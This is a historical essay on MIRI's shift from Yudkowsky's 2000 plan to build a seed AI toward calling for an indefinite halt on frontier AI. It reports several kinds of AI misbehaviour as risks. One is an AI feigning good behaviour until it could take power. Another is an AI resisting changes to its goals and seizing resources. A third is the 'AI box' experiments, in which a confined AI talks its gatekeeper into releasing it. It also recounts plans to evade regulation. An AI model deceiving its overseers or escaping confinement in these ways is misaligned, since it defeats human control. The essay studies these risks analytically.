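# From building Friendly AI first to calling for an indefinite halt

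## The terms, the institutions and the question

On 27 July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American nonprofit that aimed to create a smarter-than-human machine as soon as possible. The organisation, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, now asks governments to prevent anyone, anywhere, from building such a machine. It holds that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until researchers have solved the problem of making it safe. MIRI describes both its original aim and its current position on a single page about its history.

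People outside MIRI have also called for restraint. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, have signed a call to ban superintelligence, and employees of AI companies have asked for the industry to slow down. But MIRI's history is unusually long, and its people wrote down much of what they believed along the way. That history raises the question, for MIRI and the others, of whether the people who now want to stop gave up an early optimism about technology, or kept it and changed their minds about how to reach the future they wanted.

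### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Sources disagree about the institute's first purpose. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax returns for 2000 to 2006 gave the purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and by "Friendly" Yudkowsky meant benevolent by design. In a strategy update, chief executive Malo Bourgon writes that the founders simply wanted to build AI quickly, because they assumed that an intelligence greater than ours would also be more moral (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky then concluded that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to safety. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history, describes the institute as trying from the beginning to build *safe* advanced AI, for the enormous good it could do.

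Both versions may be partly right. The careful word could have entered the paperwork some months after the founding, since American charities file their returns after the year they cover and Yudkowsky had released a draft of his first long work on Friendly AI by April 2001. Nobody disputes that the institute itself intended to build the AI. In the Foresight Institute's 2001 notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky gave direct implementation as the long-term purpose.

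By 2011 the official mission no longer stated that ambition. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gave the mission as "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", which doesn't specify who would create it. The institute took the name MIRI on 30 January 2013 because Singularity University, a separate organisation, had just bought its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two wanted to avoid confusion between their brands. MIRI (2013) kept the mission sentence word for word, so the renaming doesn't mark a change of belief, though the institute narrowed its activity to technical research around the same time. MIRI (2025) dates its technical period from 2000 to about 2022 and describes its work since then as raising an alarm.

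Yudkowsky and Nate Soares matter most in what follows. Yudkowsky wrote the early plans and much of the theory, and his blog posts gave rise to LessWrong, an online community concerned with reasoning and AI. In 2023 he called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Soares was MIRI's executive director from 2015 to 2023 and then became its president. MIRI's main technical programme failed during his time as executive director. Together they wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller.

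### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is neither, because it can only play chess. In its definition, MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* emphasizes the economic, scientific and military activities that decide who holds power. MIRI's researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, because a machine that can do AI research can work on improving itself. Others expect it to take longer, and people who argue about "AGI" sometimes disagree about this without noticing.

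The older terms are Yudkowsky's. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he used "Singularity" to mean the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, which would then shape events. He planned to reach it through a seed AI, a program that starts out less capable than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself, using each gain in intelligence to make a better redesign, until it overtakes us. He hoped to have one by 2010.

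A program that rewrites itself many times might also rewrite its goals, or carry a small early mistake through every later version. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose benevolent goals stay stable through these rewrites. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated benevolence as something engineers have to build in through design features and cognitive architecture.

Alignment is the later, broader name for the same problem of making an AI pursue what its makers or humanity intend. The new term shifted the emphasis slightly, because friendliness is a property of the machine, whereas alignment is a relation between the machine and somebody's intentions. An AI perfectly aligned with a malicious owner would not be Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense. MIRI's current worry is more basic than this distinction, as *The Problem* argues that no developer can at present reliably give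 a superintelligence any chosen goal, good or bad.

Frontier training means training AI systems at least as capable as the strongest existing ones. Proposals to restrain it come in four kinds, which people often conflate in public debate.

| Proposal | What it stops | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Frontier training | After a stated period |
| Halt | Frontier training | When stated conditions hold; it has no end date |
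| Pacing | Nothing outright; frontier development continues more slowly | Depends on the proposal |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | The building of superintelligence; other AI development remains legal | Depends on the law |

An indefinite halt has no end date, but it need not be permanent. MIRI's 2024 update called for a halt until humanity's understanding of AI systems has drastically changed and people can keep them out of the hands of malicious or incautious actors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, would likewise end the halt once development can proceed without the risks it lists. A pause ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has learned anything. This difference is central to Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't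 Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

MIRI concedes that under a conditional halt, regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to resume. If nobody can check whether the conditions have been met, the halt might never end.

A prohibition applies to a product, whereas a halt applies to an activity. Because the product does not exist yet, people can agree to forbid it while disagreeing about which present work counts as building it, which may help explain why support for a ban is so broad. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reports more than 2,000 signatories to one statement supporting a ban, including Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. MIRI wants both a halt and a prohibition. The treaty in its *Summary* (2026) would forbid superintelligence and, to make the ban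 enforceable, would also forbid training above a fixed amount of computation. By 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than ten times that amount, so in practice the limit would halt frontier training.

Pacing is the mildest of the four. On its updates page, MIRI mentions calls by AI chief executives and over a thousand employees for a potential industry slowdown. A company can support a slowdown and still intend to build superintelligence, but someone who favours a halt must oppose building it until the conditions are met.

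MIRI also uses the term "off switch" to mean the computer chip tracking, legal powers and chain of command that would let governments shut down AI projects or impose a general ban. An off switch is preparation for a halt, but a government could build one and never use it.

The acute risk period is MIRI's name for the time when someone could build a catastrophic AI and nothing reliably prevents it. A pivotal act is an action that would end that period, possibly with the help of a limited AI. Until recently, MIRI had much more hope in a technical solution of this general kind than in any treaty, because the obstacles to negotiating and enforcing a treaty seemed so obvious. How much someone trusts diplomacy depends on their estimate of civilizational competence, which is the ability of a society's institutions to notice a danger and act on it in time.

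### A single exception

A technological optimist can consistently favour a halt, believing that technology on the whole makes life better and that societies should normally let people build things and correct mistakes as they appear, but that one technology needs different treatment. MIRI's proposals fit this view. The draft treaty explicitly allows narrow AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. Soares has suggested that researchers pursue two alternatives to AGI that someone who disliked technology in general would be unlikely to recommend: enhancing human intelligence and whole-brain emulation, which means running a human mind on a computer.

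The case for an exception is special pleading unless it names something that other technologies lack. *The Problem* contains two candidates. One is that engineers may not be able to rely on trial and error. They usually make a new technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why and trying again, but a superintelligence that pursued the wrong goal might leave nobody to try again. MIRI argues that tests on weaker systems would not show that a superintelligence was safe, because an AI with no real chance of taking power is in a different situation from one that has it, and a capable system could behave well until the chance came.

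The other possible reason for the exception is ownership. An ordinary weapon belongs to its builder and gives them an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence with its own aims would be as much an adversary to its builder as to everyone else, so there would be no advantage in building it first. Both arguments depend on the premise that nobody is close to knowing how to align such a system. A reader who thinks alignment is tractable has much less reason to accept the exception, and may see it as just the old fear of new machines.

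For MIRI, at least, the exception concerns when and how to build superintelligence. MIRI wrote in its 2024 update that it would be "an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed artificial superintelligence". Someone who wants a permanent ban disagrees with MIRI about this, but might sign the same petition.

### Five beliefs and three readings

What a person wants done about superintelligence depends on several beliefs that can change independently. The first is how good an aligned superintelligence would be. MIRI's language on this has hardly changed. It wrote of "unprecedented well-being to Earth and beyond" in its 2011 plan and of "unprecedented levels of prosperity" in its 2024 update. The second is how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe, and MIRI's view of this has changed a great deal. By its own present account, it was founded on the assumption that intelligence would bring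 morality with it. It now says that the work could easily take multiple generations of researchers, and its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

The decision to build or wait also depends on whether some other danger sets a deadline. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology, the engineering of molecular-scale machinery, was most likely to wipe out the human race, and he chose 2010 as the probable deadline for having a superhuman AI in place first. Anyone who expects a different catastrophe within ten years has a reason to gamble on building an AI in time to prevent it. Without that expectation, waiting does much less harm, though people still lose whatever good the machine would have done in the meantime.

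A fourth belief concerns whom to trust, both to build AI and to restrain it. In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted no interference from politicians and was ready to oppose or evade AI regulation. MIRI now appeals to governments and trusts no builder, rejecting the idea that the "right" people need only build AI before the "wrong" ones do. But it has little faith in governments either. Its 2024 update calls policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and recommends them because every other plan MIRI knows of looks worse.

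The fifth belief is about what to do, given the others. This is the one outsiders see, and they can easily mistake it for a whole outlook. Two people may both say "stop" even though one thinks superintelligence is worthless and the other thinks it would be the best thing humanity ever made, if anyone knew how to make it.

The change from building to halting can be read in at least two ways. The first is that halt advocates have abandoned their early optimism, in which case they should now expect less good from superintelligence than they once did, or should have grown suspicious of other technologies too. The second is that they have kept the optimism and changed the means, in which case their hopes should be the same but their beliefs about difficulty, deadlines and trust should have changed. MIRI describes its own history in the second way. Bourgon writes that the goal has always been a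 good long-term future and that only the approach has varied. But organisations like to describe their past as continuous, so texts from the time deserve more weight than recollections.

Fear may instead have driven the plan from the start. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology", Yudkowsky wrote in 2000. On this reading, the hurry of those years was already a response to a threat, so there was less untroubled optimism to lose. In the same document he also looked forward to "humanity's victory", so fear and hope were both present and the dispute is over their relative weight. Even if fear set the pace in 2000, the hope could still have survived. The answer may also differ between advocates, since Soares took charge of MIRI fifteen years after its founding and inherited the early plan rather than writing it.

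## The Plan to Singularity: building a seed AI by 2010

On January 1, 2000, Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, a long web document about how a small group could create a smarter-than-human machine within ten years. In the announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) gave the target date as 2010, "assuming we get started soon". According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he posted the plan to three mailing lists, including one for the Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. A mirror site preserves a version he last changed in April 2001, which includes his later notes alongside the older text.

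Yudkowsky believed that the world was heading for destruction if nobody intervened, and he offered the plan as a way to change its course rather than as a forecast. He wrote that he intended to spend his life carrying it out.

### From a programming language to a seed AI

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project to build on a realistic budget, so he wanted outsiders to do most of the work. They would contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone may use, inspect and improve. One would be Flare, a new programming language meant to make programs easier for an AI to read and alter. Another, Aicore, would be a general reasoning framework into which programmers could plug modules for particular subjects. Someone who wrote a module for cash-flow analysis, for example, would get planning and prediction from the framework without having to program them.

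Yudkowsky's model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced novel results in areas from game-playing to circuit design. He considered it the only serious attempt at a whole artificial mind. He found this "oddly comforting", because it meant he could infer little about his own chances from the AI field's many failures.

Volunteers alone would be too slow, so the next step was to create an industry. Earlier AI companies had promised to replace human experts and had mostly disappointed their investors. Yudkowsky chose the duller aim of helping programmers write and debug software. By his account, information technology made up half of American capital spending, which gave companies a strong reason to adopt Aicore and pay for improvements to it. This choice also served his real purpose of building a seed AI, since an AI that understands source code is partway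 to understanding its own.

After some years the industry would have the tools to build a program that could read and optimise any code, including its own. A dedicated research project, Elisson, would then turn the best version of Aicore into the seed AI. Its designers would explain every part of the seed AI to it, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the architecture, and give it the goal of thinking better. Yudkowsky expected it to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above, because its progress would speed up sharply once it could program about as well as a person.

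To run Elisson, the project would use its own computers if they were powerful enough. If not, it would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of perhaps a couple of million dollars. If even the best available machine was too weak, the researchers would keep working until a better one was built. Yudkowsky worried that people might stop buying faster computers, which would slow the improvement of chips. He hoped that AI software that needed fast computers would keep them buying.

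The new superintelligence would then use a small laboratory in the institute's basement to develop molecular nanotechnology within days. It would spread microscopic machines around the world to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots, and the world's 150,000 daily deaths would stop. This resembles what MIRI later called a pivotal act, and it would be carried out on everyone else's behalf without asking them.

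Yudkowsky estimated that a nonprofit, the "Singularity Institute", would need about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. It would employ one or two full-time developers at first and a couple of dozen people later. He hoped to release a first version of Flare within a year and to have a substantial number of Aicore users after four, which left six years for the rest of the plan. He called these times "wild guesses", and he had not yet finished designing Flare or Aicore.

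He also wrote that he was "extremely reluctant" to act as the institute's founder, and asked readers to suggest someone with more talent for running an organisation, but he became one of its three founders that July. In its early tax returns, the institute described its purpose as creating a Friendly and self-improving AI, with no mention of open source or an industry.

That omission reflected a change of strategy. According to the *Timeline*, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete on 1 September 2000. His aim was the same, but he had come to think that a seed AI might need far fewer resources than he had supposed, so far fewer people, working as a private team, could build it directly in three stages. The industry might be unnecessary, and the institute no longer intended to develop its AI in the open. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the seed AI proved harder than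 he now expected.

### Why 2010

Yudkowsky compared technologies by their CRNS ("current rate, no Singularity") dates, meaning when each would arrive if work on it continued at the present pace and none of the other technologies he was tracking came first. His date for AI, for example, assumed that nobody had yet used nanotechnology to build computers, which would make AI easier. He compared these dates to see which danger was nearest and how much a project would have to speed up to beat it.

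| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Brain modification to make adults more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking the brain to a computer | 2020 |
| Uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer | 2040 |

These were his own best guesses. For nanotechnology, he considered the prediction by Eric Drexler, the field's best-known advocate, that it would arrive in 2015, and the progress made since that prediction. He gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with 2012 as the midpoint, then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier after reports of technical breakthroughs and large investments.

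AI therefore had to arrive about ten years ahead of its CRNS date. Yudkowsky thought this was possible because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to speed up. Uploading had a thirty-year gap to close. He added in *Re: transhuman-digest V1 #562*, a message archived under January 2000, that nanotechnology weapons would come before uploading because uploading would need more advanced nanotechnology, whereas an AI could run on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer.

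Yudkowsky did not consider 2010 the most likely date for success, and he preferred 2005 in case nanotechnology came early. He wrote in the plan that he would be "overjoyed" to have until 2020. This is some evidence that he was hurrying out of fear, since someone who wanted the Singularity as soon as possible for its own sake would have had less reason to welcome a later deadline. He also thought delay was harmful because people would go on dying in the meantime, but that was true whatever the deadline, and he based his dates on nanotechnology.

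The plan's deadline depended on the danger of a war fought with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky worried about this more than about an accident in which self-replicating machines consumed everything. He expected powerful organisations to develop nanoweapons as fast as they could, try to keep them from everyone else, and use them at once for blackmail or attack. He argued that nanoweapons lacked the built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely. But he admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture, and he had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or of what it could do at each one.

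Yudkowsky had already estimated that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less", in an email quoted by Den Otter (1999) in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a reply on the Extropians mailing list dated 25 March 1999. In the same email he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI and put nanowar before 2015. His most optimistic date for Elisson was 2006, while his earliest date for nanowar was 2003. Nanowar came first in both comparisons, which is why he told the list that he was not being picky about what kind of Singularity he would accept.

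The plan also covered what to do if nanotechnology arrived before AI. Some people might survive in space stations, and Yudkowsky suggested designing these in advance. He thought it would be more effective to design a seed AI for the enormously fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible, since their speed could compensate for a cruder design. If the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war, civilisation might recover in ten to fifty years and face the same race between nanotechnology and AI. He therefore proposed storing knowledge about AI somewhere likely to survive, such as Australia, so that survivors could build the seed AI.

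### Choosing between futures

Yudkowsky called the skill of choosing between possible futures "navigation" and based it on a simple rule. The rule is to estimate, for each action, the probability of every future that might follow, multiply each probability by the value of that future, and add up the results. The best choice is the action with the highest total. Economists call each action's total its expected value.

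Yudkowsky gave an example with two actions. The first has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity. For the second, the chances are 20 per cent and 45 per cent. He didn't assign values to these futures, so we can't tell from his figures alone which action is better.

Suppose the Singularity is worth 100 points, nanowar is worth −*N*, and a future with neither is worth 0. The first action is then worth 50 − 0.3*N* and the second 45 − 0.2*N*.

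| Cost of nanowar (*N*) | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44 | 41 |
| 50 | 35 | 35 |
| 100 | 20 | 25 |
| 1,000 | −250 | −155 |

The two actions are equally good when nanowar is half as bad as the Singularity is good. If nanowar is worse than that, the second action is better. Anyone who thinks human extinction is at least as bad as the Singularity is good should therefore accept a five-point drop in the chance of the Singularity in exchange for a ten-point drop in the chance of nanowar.

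The example also leaves a 20 per cent chance of neither event under the first action and 35 per cent under the second. Yudkowsky did not think such futures could last, because he believed life as we know it "ends either when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds". If that is right, only the final chance of a Singularity matters, and the harm done by nanowar no longer affects the comparison. The second action is then better as long as more than a third of the undecided futures eventually end in a Singularity. It mostly offers extra time, and the value of that time depends on what people are likely to do with it.

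Yudkowsky said he had never done such calculations for a real decision. He thought it was enough to get the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten, and that the method was the wrong tool if the answer still depended on small changes in the assumptions. By that standard, his own example is too close to call for anyone who thinks nanowar is about half as bad as the Singularity is good. He was more confident about some other cases. For example, he thought people who would rather reach the Singularity by uploading humans than by building an AI should not sabotage AI projects, because fighting among people who all wanted a Singularity would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

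His first rule of navigation was "Don't toast the planet; don't lose permanently." Many advocates of a halt could adopt it unchanged, but in 2000 he took it as a reason to hurry, because he thought the planet was already headed for destruction.

### Opposition and regulation

Yudkowsky wrote that "the doomsayers and slowsayers and Luddites always prove mistaken" about jobs, because technology creates new work to replace the old. But he conceded that economies can only adapt so fast, and recommended holding back on AI applications that might cause mass unemployment while encouraging others, such as educational AI. So he was already willing to treat some technologies differently, though he planned to do so by choosing what to work on, not by law.

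He expected a substantial part of the public to react badly to the Singularity, either on moral principle or because of reflexes learned from watching *Star Trek*. He thought a complete and enforceable ban on AI research unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. Still, to help the project evade regulation, he advised supporters to keep copies of their work in several offshore locations and to bear in mind that the project might have to move to Australia or even China. Under a complete ban, it might have to go underground, with anonymous programmers submitting encrypted code. He thought there was "some slight chance" that legislators would not pass a ban if they could see that it would only drive the work abroad.

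The setting encouraged this attitude. *The Extropian Creed*, a hostile essay about the movement, describes its members as wanting to get rid of governments and moral strictures, and Yudkowsky's own emails carried the line "Voting for Libertarians". But he also argued, independently of his politics, that trying to suppress a technology "only inflicts more damage", and that in any large group at least one person will do the thing you are afraid of. So although he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world, he proposed building a seed AI before it arrived rather than trying to suppress it.

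He took the same view of a danger within AI. He thought that if AI programs far short of human intelligence became part of all the world's software, the result could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology, though he declined to explain publicly how. He saw no reason to help this happen and no point in trying to prevent it.

Secrecy suited the plan better than persuasion. *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described the timeline Yudkowsky hoped for. Early on 8 January 2008, the institute's seed AI would start running on spare computing power donated from around the world, after a press release that avoided the word "Singularity". At 9 a.m. Eastern time it would begin to rewrite itself wholesale, and by 2 p.m. the Singularity would have happened everywhere, with "no time to panic". *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a companion to the plan, described the alternative as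 a "madhouse", in which people watched the change coming and had time to react. Yudkowsky later dropped the idea of running the AI across the internet, mainly because such a public project would give regulators and protesters an easy target.

### Why safety could wait

The plan's table of contents has no heading about how to make the AI benevolent. Yudkowsky did want later versions of Aicore to have a safe goal system with almost all the precautions a real AI would need, but this was one of many technical requirements. By contrast, he thought the danger of the nanotechnology race justified organising an entire industry.

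One reason was Yudkowsky's view of morality. In Yudkowsky (1998), an exchange on 6 December with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he argued that if a course of action really is the moral one, minds after the Singularity will follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion. Bostrom doubted that superintelligence implied morality. He pointed out that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he saw no threshold of intelligence beyond which wickedness would become impossible.

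Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Subjective Morality*, wrote on 11 January that he didn't have a clue what the right morality was, and that he wanted to build superintelligences partly to find out. In a message with the same heading the next day, Yudkowsky (1999) suggested defining objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI" (superintelligence). He expected all superintelligences to make the same choice, or at least that they would all reject some options as wrong.

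The definition makes it impossible for a superintelligence to be immoral only by changing what "immoral" means. Superintelligences might all agree on something that humans would find horrifying, and Bostrom's doubt would still apply, though it would have to be worded differently. If a superintelligence killed people, it wouldn't help them that its reasoning was correct.

The belief also affected the engineering. If a mind can discover the right goals by thinking, its designers don't need to supply them, and might do harm by supplying the wrong ones. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Posthuman mind control*, claimed on 25 February that he could write an AI that ran without initial goals, and that leaving them out was simpler. In MIRI's later view, this would be among the most dangerous designs imaginable.

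Yudkowsky was less optimistic than this suggests. In another message of the period, he recalled once predicting that the "Powers", his word for superintelligent beings, would be ethical. He had been happy with this prediction until he admitted to himself that he had no idea what "ethical" meant. He now wrote that the Singularity was like a tidal wave that "does not turn to our wishes", and that people might or might not get what they wanted from it. Bourgon's later summary, that the founders assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality, is accurate but incomplete. Yudkowsky trusted a superintelligence to be correct about morality, but he was much less sure that people would like the answer.

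A second argument required even less trust. In the March 1999 thread, den Otter accused Yudkowsky of overestimating the danger from nanotechnology and underestimating the danger from superintelligence, a comparison he described as "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". He wanted people to escape into space and delay the Singularity by almost any means. His reasons were openly selfish, since he would accept only a Singularity in which he himself became superintelligent, but MIRI now ranks the two dangers in much the same way.

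Yudkowsky (1999) replied the same day. He argued that if every person insisted on becoming the one superintelligence, they would sabotage one another and nobody's chance could exceed one in a hundred. He also considered a Mars colony impractical. His main argument was that delay made a killing war more likely, and that the chance of a future with neither nanotechnological destruction nor a superintelligence was "as close to zero as makes no difference". He preferred a superintelligence, which might spare people, to nanotechnology, which certainly would not. He therefore concluded that creating a superintelligence as fast as possible was the best course "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile.

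The argument is valid if there really is no third possibility. When the alternative is certain death, even a 10 per cent chance of a friendly superintelligence is worth taking. But if people have a 50 per cent chance of surviving without one, they should wait until they can improve the odds of a friendly one. Yudkowsky's case for speed therefore depended on nanotechnology arriving, though it could still hold if there were serious doubts about whether intelligence brings goodness.

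### What happened

The seed AI was never built, the open-source AI industry in the original plan never got started, and the nanowar never happened. The institute began work on Flare in July 2001, under a developer named Dmitriy Myshkin, but cancelled it in 2003, according to the *Timeline*. By then Yudkowsky had given up the belief that a superintelligence would necessarily follow human morality.

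He had allowed up to a 30 per cent chance of survival, so the world's survival past 2015 does not by itself show that his estimate of the danger was wrong. The absence of the weapons is stronger evidence. He had been 95 per cent confident that nanotechnology would arrive by 2020, but nobody had built the self-replicating molecular machines he feared by then. Two decades had passed without a superintelligence or a nanowar, and he had given that kind of future almost no chance.

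## Creating Friendly AI: safety before speed, 2001–2010

Yudkowsky first worked on making an AI benevolent to fix a small flaw in his own argument. In 2000 he thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was, so nobody could have a legitimate reason to oppose it. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if nothing was really right or wrong. One of them was Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and presumably didn't want to die. Yudkowsky decided that the AI needed a fallback morality in case it couldn't find the right goals by reasoning alone. He described this in a 2008 autobiographical post, *That Tiny Note of Discord*.

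By June 2001 the fallback had grown into *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length work. He still wanted the institute to build the AI soon.

### Goals that may be mistaken

Yudkowsky wanted a design that would still work when the AI was far more intelligent than its makers. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, and he assumed that nobody could restrain it by force. This excluded the most popular idea of the time, giving AIs unbreakable rules like science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. An AI that obeys a rule against its own wishes has a reason to look for a way around it. Yudkowsky wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

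Programmers also can't list the right action for every situation. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road people should drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A traffic-control AI that shared this goal could settle the question by looking at the facts. But the programmers might describe the goal wrongly too.

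Yudkowsky's solution, which he called "external reference semantics", was to make the AI uncertain about its own goals. In an ordinary program, the goal in the code is correct by definition. In his design, the goal is the AI's best current guess at what its makers were trying to describe, and whatever they tell it is evidence of what they meant, much as a camera image is evidence about a room.

Suppose the makers of a traffic AI have told it to reduce accidents. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they meant reported accidents and a 20 per cent chance that they meant actual ones, so it proposes closing the office that records them. A programmer objects. If the makers had meant reported accidents, the programmer would object only by mistake, say 5 per cent of the time. If they had meant actual accidents, the programmer would object 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes's theorem, the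 probability that they meant actual accidents is now

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82.

One objection has raised the probability from 20 to 82 per cent, so the AI drops the plan. An AI with the fixed goal of reducing reports would have learned only that the programmer was an obstacle to that goal.

The AI would also consider how it came to have its goals. If it knew that people had tried to express an intention in its code, it could treat a line that didn't fit that intention as an error and fix it. Yudkowsky's ideal was an AI that would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was.

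This only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to specify correctly what the programmers' statements are evidence about. An AI with the wrong specification would reason carefully to the wrong goal. Yudkowsky hoped that the AI's own understanding would solve much of this problem. He discussed a story in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into computers, killing everyone. The story alarms us because we know that this would be unfriendly, and he thought that an AI might come to understand that too. But an AI could understand what people want without having that as its goal, so its programmers would first have to connect its goals to people's intentions.

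Engineers have to build morality into an AI before it can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky later explained why with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A machine with bad goals would resist changing them for the same reason. If that's right, engineers can't build the intelligence first and add the morality afterwards.

### Did the institute turn to risk in 2005?

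The institute was concerned with risk by 2001, though short histories often date this concern to 2005, when, according to the *Timeline*, it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky called AI an existential risk, Bostrom's term for something that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. He noted that Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven possible causes of sudden extinction. In 2002 he ran two "AI box" experiments, in which he played a confined AI and persuaded a human gatekeeper to let him out.

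The later date makes more sense as a rough guide to behaviour, because in 2001 Yudkowsky did not see the risk as a reason to slow down. He expected even a very rushed project to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly, so a careful team would fall only slightly behind a careless one.

He also thought waiting would make the problem worse. Faster computers make it easier to build an AI, since brute force can replace some of the insight, but they don't make it easier to give the AI good goals. With enough computing power, any good programmer might build one, and eventually someone might do it by accident. Yudkowsky guessed that under those conditions humanity might survive ten leading AI projects but not a hundred. He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI was shortly after computers became powerful enough to run one. He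 still worried about nanotechnology, but he thought a Friendly AI would do more to make nanotechnology safe than safe nanotechnology would do to make AI safe.

### The reversal of 2002

Yudkowsky dated his real change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done if they had worked. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he had intended to build the gun, load it and pull the trigger. He had acknowledged the possibility of failure in 2001 without feeling that it could actually happen. He finally understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his intentions or arguments.

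He traced the mistake to his childhood. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalled his father saying that if the present system had existed earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle, a science-fiction writer who argued against predictions that the world was running out of resources. He came to see history as a struggle between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccination and anaesthetics. Then, in 1997 or 1998, an argument about defences against nanotechnology made him notice that humanity might die out. He decided to rush to build AI first, "Just like I'd been originally planning to do, but now, with a different reason."

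If Yudkowsky remembered this correctly, he already wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible because he expected it to be wonderful, and the danger of nanotechnology gave him another argument for doing so. But he was writing a decade later to teach readers about self-deception, and he may have exaggerated his earlier carelessness. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he described his 2001 interest in Friendly AI as a contingency plan for an unlikely event, but he sounds much more worried in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he wrote that the future of humanity was at stake.

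Part of the error he found in 2002 was judging AI projects against one another. AI researchers told him that if they delayed to work on safety, less careful people would overtake them, and he had once said the same. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he replied that even the best available project could kill everyone, because being better than the others would not make it safe. He wrote that only one rule could have saved him in his earlier ignorance: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

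On its own, the rule is too strong. Someone on a sinking ship should get into a lifeboat without first proving it sound, and in 1999 Yudkowsky had thought humanity was in roughly that position. But he had also come to believe that Friendly designs were a tiny fraction of the possible ones. When people asked how he could be sure their designs would fail, he compared them to someone asking how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery. Taking a chance that close to zero gains almost nothing and gives up whatever hope there is in waiting.

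### Why a careless success would be fatal

The institute later explained the danger to outsiders in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that an AI could destroy humanity without hating anyone. People need energy and materials to live, and a superintelligence would find other uses for both. If it took all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own project, humans would be unlikely to survive. They also warned, as MIRI does today, that the AI might imitate benevolence while it was weak.

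They also explained why ordinary reliability would not be enough. A self-improving AI might make a million changes to its code, any of which could be catastrophic. If each change independently has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive them all is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37 per cent. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post from late 2008, Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would last through a billion changes. For a 99 per cent chance of that, the risk from each change would have to be about one in a hundred billion. Testing could not establish such a figure, so he wanted something close to mathematical proof.

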